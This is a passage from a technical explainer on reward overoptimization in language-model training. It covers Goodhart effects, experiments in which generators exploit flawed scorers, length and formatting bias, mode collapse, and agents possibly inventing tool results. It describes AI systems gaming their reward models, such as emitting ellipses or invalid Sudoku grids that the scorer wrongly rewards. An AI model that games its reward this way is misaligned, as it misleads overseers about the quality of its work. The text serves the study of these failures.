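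| 64 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.72 | 0.319 |

In the table, the proxy reward keeps rising with n, while true quality peaks at n = 9 and then drops. From n = 35 on, the selected answer is worse on average than a single unselected one. With few samples, selection mostly replaces A and B with C, because C is four times as common as D and usually turns up first. With many samples, the batch almost always contains both, and the scorer picks D.

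This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary management in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton use a taxonomy that divides the effect into four kinds. In the *regressional* kind, selection picks up random error, as in the normal example. In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes answers beyond the range where the measure worked. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the scorer's training data, but if a model keeps lengthening its answers, the extra length eventually stops making them better.

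In the *causal* kind, the scorer relies on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the *adversarial* kind, the model manipulates the scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not extend to models that could.

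### Where the scorer's errors come from

The example assumes that D scores too high. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such scores to three faults in the data used to train a scorer: systematic labelling mistakes, accidental correlations, and kinds of text that the data don't cover. The researchers simulated all three with Sudoku. A generator received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to write the rest. A program can check a finished grid, so the researchers knew the true quality of every output.

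One experiment on labelling mistakes used a scorer trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Only 500 of those labels were wrong, but the 500 mislabelled grids were the only ones in the data that ended in a 7. The scorer judged 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids that ended in 7. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the scorer, the generator's average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, and about 85% ended in 7.

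Accidental correlations caused a similar problem even when all the labels were correct. In a second dataset, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among their last nine cells, so a scorer could do very well by checking those cells for repeats. The scorer reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids. Early in reinforcement learning, the generator produced about 133,000 continuations without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were wrong, and the wrong ones still received an average reward of 0.98.

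Pang and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinese-to-English translation. Their scorer had learned to rate each word from errors that expert annotators marked in real translations, and it gave an ellipsis close to the maximum reward. As the translation model trained, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters.

For text that the data don't cover, they also point to an earlier negotiation program that drifted into incomprehensible sentences. Its reward function had not specified how to treat them.

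These experiments used small specialised models, and the researchers planted the Sudoku faults deliberately. They also chose the KL penalty that gave the highest proxy reward, which favours exploitation, so we can't infer from the results how often this happens in large language models. The results do show why a scorer's test accuracy poorly predicts its behaviour under selection. Accuracy is an average over the test set, and selection changes which answers the scorer judges. A pattern that appears in 0.05% of the data barely affects accuracy until a generator writes it most of the time.

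### Measuring overoptimization

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 models to measure how answer quality rises and then falls. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and labelled the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

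They describe the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Two curves fitted the results, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy and on the method:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 100, for example, the curve would predict losing the whole gain at about 5 million samples. The four-answer example loses its gain much sooner, because its worst answer is also fairly common.

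The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported near its start, where it implies an infinite slope. The researchers found both curves by trying different formulas on the data and did not derive either one.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so quality fell less under the same pressure. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

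Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. The curves looked more alike when the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in effect it only stopped training earlier. The researchers caution that this finding about the penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

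They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model during training. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay constant, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with one round. Fresh labels can correct errors that appear when the model writes text unlike the reward model's training data. They don't remove the regressional part of the problem, because each new reward model still has random errors.

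#### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train directly on preferred and rejected answers. The best known, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), solves the tilting formula for the reward. If the optimal model multiplies base probabilities by exp(r/β), then the reward r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, up to a constant for each prompt. Training can therefore adjust the language model's probabilities until they predict the human choices.

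In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment algorithms overoptimize too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, the share of comparisons they won first rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results came after a quarter of the training data.

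The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The experiments therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't establish the exact formula. Model size mattered more than it had in 2022. The smallest model began overoptimizing almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. In these methods, the language model also acts as the reward model, so a larger model is probably also a better scorer.

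Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training statistics could predict the decline. For DPO, the model's accuracy in identifying the preferred answer had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries.

#### How much data supports how much selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. If true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain in quality cannot exceed

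σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, more selection can't raise the ceiling, though it can still amplify the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

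They tested the rule by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searching for the best n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The first two are too close to tell which is right, although the square root fit better for larger proxies. With either curve, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

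### Does quality turn only once?

If true quality has a single peak, a developer can search for it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that it does for methods with one adjustable setting, such as n in best-of-n. They order the base model's answers by their proxy percentile u. Their theorem requires both the ratio of an answer's probability at any setting to its probability at any lower one, and the rate at which its log-probability changes with the setting, to increase with u. Best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so that rate is 1/n + log u, and it meets both conditions.

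The theorem's conclusion is that average true quality, if it is bounded, either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. There are then four regimes:

- **Monotonic improvement:** stronger selection always helps.
- **Reward hacking:** quality rises and then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** quality falls and then rises, as it might if the scorer misjudges ordinary answers but recognises excellent ones.
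- **Immediate decline:** stronger selection always hurts.

They link the regimes to whether quality rises or falls as the proxy score increases at each end of the ranking. In the four-answer example, quality rises from A to B at the bottom and falls from C to D at the top, the pattern they link to reward hacking.

However, the theorem is too general. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles have a quality of 1, and all others have a quality of 0. Best-of-n then has an average quality of 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.37 at n = 100, so quality changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if quality rises up to some percentile of the proxy ranking and falls after it, as in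 the four-answer example. Even then, if that percentile is low enough, quality falls from the second sample on.

One remedy, called *hedging*, is to tune the strength of selection. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, then solves for the setting at which the slope of true quality is zero. The developer can tune n, or tune λ in *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0, the choice is random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A third option draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, this very closely approximates exponential tilting without further training.

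In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range. Even when the errors affected just the top 5% of answers, a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They also trained small proxy models on labels from a larger reward model, with up to 25% of the labels corrupted. Tuning usually found the peak. In some cases the proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, and it was best not to select at all.

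Hedging requires true scores for the calibration sample, but developers use a proxy because they lack such scores. Hedging is practical when a developer can afford an expensive judge for a limited number of answers but not for everyday use. If that judge has faults, HedgeTune will tune towards them.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the model, but whether this limits the damage from a bad score depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution has a *light tail* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially with its size, as in a bell curve. With a *heavy tail*, the probability shrinks more slowly. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a few fortunes are thousands of times larger than the average.

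*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error in the proxy reward is light-tailed, loosening the penalty for diverging from the base model lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true quality. But if the error is heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model.

Suppose, for example, that the base model produces an answer whose proxy reward has an error above t with probability 1/t². A new model behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes only answers with an error above one million. Its average proxy reward is higher by roughly 1,000 points or more. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.001 times the logarithm of one over those answers' original probability, which is less than 0.03. Almost every output is the same as before, so true quality hardly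 changes. With a larger threshold and an even smaller share of extreme answers, we can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small.

The same method fails when the errors are normally distributed. If they have a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.03 can raise their average by at most about 0.24 points. Extreme errors are so rare that reaching them takes more divergence than the extra reward justifies.

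Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, but it can still fail when the errors in those scores are heavy-tailed. If the errors are also independent of quality, the very highest scores come almost entirely from error, so the quality of the selected answer falls back towards the base model's average as n grows.

Kwa and colleagues adapted an optimisation method to search for extreme scores in existing reward models, and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world. A reward based on money earned or pages viewed might have this particular problem, but a pass-or-fail test is safe from it because its score has a ceiling.

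The four-answer example shows that a score can cause problems without a heavy tail. Exponential tilting depends on the size of D's score, and no β raises average true quality above about 0.54, while best-of-n reaches 0.65.

### Is best-of-n the wrong way to use a flawed scorer?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n makes poor use of an imperfect reward model, even with the ideal n. They use ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected answers can be up to n times as large, and the root-mean-square error up to √n times. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this allows an average error of up to 0.8 on answers selected as the best of 64.

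A larger n also makes it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, so a developer can't reduce the risk by lowering n without also making a good answer less likely. The researchers prove that in the worst case, even the best n leaves a loss in true quality on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a loss on the order of ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the best possible method when the ideal model makes no answer vastly more likely than the base model does.

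An alternative to best-of-n gives each answer a weight of max(0, (score − λ)/β), where λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Above λ, this weight grows linearly with the score, whereas the weight in tilting grows exponentially. The resulting distribution maximises the proxy reward minus a chi-squared divergence penalty, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than the KL penalty used in tilting. Extra samples only improve the approximation to this fixed distribution, so the guaranteed quality doesn't decline as the number of samples, n, grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but the accuracy of the new method did not show this decline.

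Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, how often the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose.

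They argue for changing the measures because reward models learn from comparisons, so the absolute size of a score may have no clear meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects. They also point out that in the 2025 experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the chi-squared method, by giving better answers or needing fewer samples.

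Sriraman and Block note that the two results don't formally contradict each other. Both papers also find that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is too large, and the new variant adds a different penalty on unlikely answers to prevent this. The disagreement is about whether the size of a failure matters. Suppose that D in the four-answer example is a dangerous fabrication with a true quality of −10 instead of 0.1. It was already the worst answer, so no win rate changes, and the best of 7 still beats an ordinary answer 73% of the time. But its average quality is now −0.69, compared with 0.29 for the base model. Win rate is a sensible measure for the tone of a chat reply, where a bad answer does little harm. For advice about drug doses, average quality is the better guide, because a few terrible answers can outweigh many small improvements.

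## Does asking for a very high score select for luck?

In the four-answer example, each answer always gets the same score, but many real scores depend partly on chance, such as which rater reads an answer or what a search engine returns. An attempt can then score highly because of what the model did or because a chance event helped. A model trained on high-scoring attempts can copy the actions in them, but it can't make the chance events happen again.

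Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that asking for a high return can do worse than choosing at random. In one version of their example, a program chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its training data contain both actions equally often. Only gambles ever gave 1, so a program asked for a return of 1 always gambles. It averages 0.1, while choosing at random would average 0.5. More data would not help, because the program has already learned the correct probabilities.

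Asking for 0.9 fixes this case, but sometimes no requested score works. Suppose that attempts either succeed or fail, and that a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a program asked to succeed still picks the bad action half the time because of its lucky successes. The program's success rate is 50%, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for the good action alone.

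### How much chance is too much?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that each of H steps pays between 0 and 1, that the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε, and that a share α of past attempts earned exactly the requested return. If the program subtracts each reward from its target as it goes, its average return falls short of the request by at most

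ε(1/α + 2)H²

With ten steps and ε = 0.001, requesting a return that half of past attempts earned leads to a shortfall of at most 0.4 points. For a return that only 1% of them earned, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. The rarer the requested return, the more likely luck explains the attempts that earned it. If ε is zero and the data contain the requested return, there is no shortfall.

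Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a request is reliably achievable only if knowing that an attempt met it doesn't change the odds of the chance events that followed its actions. In their example, which fails this test, one action always pays 1, and one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The past attempts that earned 1 include only that gamble's wins, so a program asked for 1 takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

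Their remedy, ESPER, labels each attempt with the average return of its group instead of its own return. It groups attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict chance events. In the example, each group could contain all the attempts that took the same action. Winning and losing gambles then both get the label −2.5, and asking for a return of 1 selects only the safe action.

In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle game with random elements, a decision transformer won about 60% of the time at its best, while ESPER won about 80%. Training the decision transformer on all 5 million steps of the dataset instead of 5% did not improve it. The Connect Four result is harder to interpret because the paper reports the decision transformer's best average return as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the results table. ESPER depends on learning a good model of the environment, which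 may be difficult outside games.

### Return thresholds

Developers often ask for a return above some cut-off instead of an exact return. Russo compares this practice, called *return thresholding*, with a labelling rule that preserves the original goal. The rule scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate under these "faithful" labels equals the average scaled return, so his guarantee that success conditioning never lowers the success rate also applies to the average return.

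A threshold is a proxy for those labels. Russo shows that, at any given state,

(improvement with the proxy) / (improvement with faithful labels) = √(proxy influence / faithful influence) × alignment

Influence, the action-influence defined earlier, measures how strongly the chance of success depends on the action. Alignment is the correlation, across actions, between advantage under the proxy and advantage under the true return. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply without ranking them wrongly. The table applies the formula to the choice between the safe 0.9 and the gamble.

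| What counts as success | Square root of influence | Alignment | Chance of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Return above 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Return above 0.95 | 1.00 | −1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The top threshold separates the two actions most sharply, but it favours the wrong one. With only two actions, alignment must be either 1 or −1. Russo's larger example has 100 slot-machine arms, which the initial policy pulls equally often. One special arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts mostly fall near 0 or 1.

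At a threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others. Conditioning on success raises its share of pulls from 1% to about 3%, while faithful labels raise it only to 1.8%. At a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%, so its share falls to about 0.2% and the most volatile arms gain the most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail, not a high average.

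### Requests beyond the data

If no past attempt reached the requested score, there are no examples from which to calculate the probability of each action. The model's behaviour then depends on how its network extrapolates, which the training objective doesn't control. Chen and colleagues found that in some Atari games, such as Seaquest, their decision transformer could extrapolate successfully when prompted with a return higher than any in its data.

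Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the effect of asking for a very high score depends on both the data and the network. They compared a decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current state and the target score together. On three datasets from a simulated walking robot, RvS handled excessive target scores well when the data included enough good attempts. When most attempts were poor, its performance dropped sharply once the target score passed a certain point. The decision transformer remained steady on all three datasets.

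They suspected that the transformer stayed steady because it could ignore an unfamiliar target. To test this, they merged the target and the state into a single input, which made the target harder to ignore. Performance then fell quickly when the requested score was too high. A model that copes well with an impossible request may therefore be falling back on its usual good behaviour, without getting closer to what the user asked for.

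A requested score can also be achievable but missing from the data. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) describes a two-step problem with no chance events and a best possible total of 2. No recorded attempt earns 2 from the start, and both opening actions appear equally often among attempts that earned 1. If the network treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, it still sometimes picks the worse opening. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another example without chance events, in which learning to prefer the better opening takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts for H steps, or about 10 billion for 20 steps. The method therefore doesn't guarantee results like those of Chen and colleagues, who obtained shortest paths from random walks.

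Developers can avoid out-of-range requests by offering only scores that occur in the data, as Quark does with its quantile tokens. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applies the same idea to dialogue. *Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model choose its own target in text adventure games. The program picks the score g that maximises P(g) · exp(αg), where P(g) is the model's probability for that score. This favours high scores but penalises improbable ones. With α at 10 or 20, the model did about as well as one given each game's maximum score. Choosing targets this way keeps them realistic but doesn't separate luck from skill, since past players may have reached a likely score by luck.

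### When chance enters language generation

As we saw earlier, for plain text, imitating successes exactly, token by token, gives the same answers as the filter. A fixed grader will give those answers the same scores again.

A noisy grader can break this link. Suppose that every rater scores a plain answer 6 out of 7, while a provocative answer gets 7 from 30% of raters and 2 from the rest. The provocative answer averages only 3.5, but if each answer is rated once and a filter keeps only those scored 7, it will keep only provocative answers. Averaging more ratings helps. With five raters, the provocative answer's average reaches 6 only about 3% of the time.

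Users and tools add chance partway through an attempt. Suppose an agent checks a second source half the time, and is right 90% of the time when it checks and 60% when it doesn't. The agent checks in 60% of its successful transcripts, so a model trained on them checks a little more often, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. But none of those transcripts show a mistake caused by skipping the check. To find the lucky successes, developers have to run the task again and see how often the approach works, because grading the same transcript again won't reveal them.

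Chance also weakens Russo's guarantee for imperfect imitation. The earlier limit of √(Δ/2) becomes √(MΔ/2), where M is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often successful attempts visit a state to how often the exact success-conditioned policy visits it. For plain text, M is 1. If a helpful search result appears in half of successful transcripts but only 5% of new runs of that policy, M is at least 10, which makes the limit more than three times as large.

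### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A related problem arises when the people who produced the training data knew something that the data leave out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the training data contains a prize. The data show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

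A model trained on these data has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%, because it treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*. To avoid it, the model must treat its own actions as *interventions*, which can affect later events but aren't evidence about facts that were already settled.

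They show how the mistake compounds in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The failure cuts the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any one other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double after a failure. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, an imitator making this mistake mostly kept pulling a wrong arm. When the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

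Asking for a high score can cause the same mistake. Winning attempts at a card game often had favourable hidden cards, so a program asked to win may play as though the hidden cards were favourable. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action and gives no information about the hidden state of the world.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that lacks the information to name a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a stated name usually comes from someone who knew it, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and build on it in later sentences. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the prompt or the environment supplies enough information about the missing facts.

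Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's text to its training data only confirms its delusions, while Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes them. The results differ because the second procedure includes feedback from the environment. After the model has opened many boxes at random and found frogs in half of them, the data no longer support the belief that its choices reveal the prize. This correction fails if developers keep only the successful attempts, because every opened box in the data then contains a prize.

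Douglas and colleagues also found that conditioning on success can make a model too cautious. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first-round heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually play a heart later. A model trained on these players and asked to win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would always win after starting with a diamond. It wins two-thirds of its games. Retraining on its own games raises this to three-quarters, and a second round to five-sixths.

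These results suggest a risk for tool-using agents. A transcript contains both the model's tool calls and the tools' results. If developers train the model to predict all the text in only successful transcripts, it learns to write mostly favourable tool results. If the surrounding software then fails to stop the model after a call and insert the real result, the model may invent one and build on it. This is an inference from experiments with small games, which don't measure how often current agents invent tool results. Leaving tool results out of the text the model learns to predict would reduce the risk, but could also remove useful training. Gontier and colleagues found that training their model to predict the game's replies raised its average score from 25% to 33% of the human maximum, although it never used those predictions during play.

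## What happens to length, style and variety?

Selecting for high reward changes the form of a model's writing as well as its content, and form is easier to measure than quality. Models trained on human ratings tend to write longer answers with more formatting, and to give similar answers when they receive the same request twice.

### Length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings: general questions with human preferences, technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and conversations with machine-generated preferences.

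They grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average reward before and after training. If training improves the content, reward should rise within the groups. If it mainly adds length, answers should move from the short groups to the long ones, with little change in reward within each group.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
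| Average tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 98% figure is uncertain because few answers had the same length before and after training. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and length explained 85% of the gain. Length may have mattered less for the technical answers because they were already close to the length limit.

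For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a target length and less for shorter or longer answers. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as those trained on a real reward model. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. On general questions, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers produced longer answers than training on length did (an average of 141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons against 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

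The researchers trace the bias to the reward models. On general questions, always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the human choices, and the reward model matched only 61.5%. Its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Balancing worked much better for technical questions, where the model trained that way wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard RLHF model 57% of the time.

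More recent evidence suggests that length bias persists but has limits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that an uncorrected reward model's scores rise little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. It also notes that part of the correlation between length and score is legitimate, because longer answers can contain more information. Correcting for length alone may not be enough, since a reward model's biases can be linked. In another 2026 experiment the paper cites, training a model to exploit either length or flattery also increased the other.

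### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and the top-ranking reward models of the time strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. Less than 1% of biased examples in the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. A tiny share of wrong labels had a similar effect in the Sudoku experiment.

Best-of-n and repeated rounds of DPO both exploited the bias, because adding bold text is usually easier than improving an answer. Formatting could also raise a model's rank on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, so a higher rank may partly reflect better formatting. The 2026 findings above concern length and flattery, so they don't show whether newer reward models still have these preferences.

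### Why variety falls

*Mode collapse* is the loss of variety in a model's outputs after training, as a few kinds of answer take most of the probability. An exact Bayesian update wouldn't cause it among answers with the same reward. Suppose the base model writes ten bedtime stories equally often and the reward model gives them all the same score. The update then leaves each at 10%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the base model can write keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

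However, "some probability" can be very small. Suppose one of ten good stories scores 0.2 points higher than the other nine, a difference so slight that annotators would choose it over any one of them only 55% of the time. With β = 0.05, the exactly optimal model writes that story 86% of the time, leaving 14% for the other nine. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single output comes from maximising average reward, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it.

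Trained models can also lose variety that the exact update would keep. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model which has found one high-reward way of answering often gets stuck on it instead of exploring others that may be equally good. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence in RLHF, which only lightly penalises a model for leaving out good answers. Pre-training penalises such omissions heavily, so pre-trained models cover a wide range of text, including some that nobody would write.

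One proposed remedy is to reverse the direction of the penalty, so that it averages over the base model's outputs instead of the trained model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that this doesn't prevent collapse either. Suppose the base model uses the best strategy 20% of the time, its reward is 1 point higher than that of every alternative, and β = 0.05. At the optimum, the usual penalty leaves the alternatives with a combined probability of less than one in a hundred million. The reversed penalty leaves them with about 4%, and the best strategy still has the other 96%.

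### Comparing the training methods

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of getting a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, applied best-of-16 to the fine-tuned model, and trained it further with RLHF. For the fine-tuned and RLHF models, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted one another.

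RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, though a measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Variety across summaries of different posts also fell, but by less, so RLHF made summaries somewhat more alike regardless of the post. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and showed no such drop across posts, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop.

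When the researchers raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post became less varied and generally worse. The paper doesn't explain why variety fell, although the formula for the optimum suggests that a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied fine-tuned one.

The experiment's initial tests on following general instructions showed no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The comparison starts with a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't measure any variety already lost in fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of individual token predictions and of whole outputs.

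### A preference for familiar text

The explanations so far concern the training objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data would cause mode collapse even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in annotators' choices *typicality bias*, and model it as

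r(x) = true quality + α · log π₀(x)

where the base probability π₀(x) stands for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^γ · exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ. Suppose the base model tells one coffee joke twice as often as another that is just as funny. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model tells the first joke four times as often as the second. A weaker KL penalty increases the effect of the bias, so if β is only a fifth of α, the trained model tells the first joke 64 times as often.

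To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. Annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but less clear evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more typical and more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the test measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, the equivalent α for a 100-token answer is about a hundredth of the estimate.

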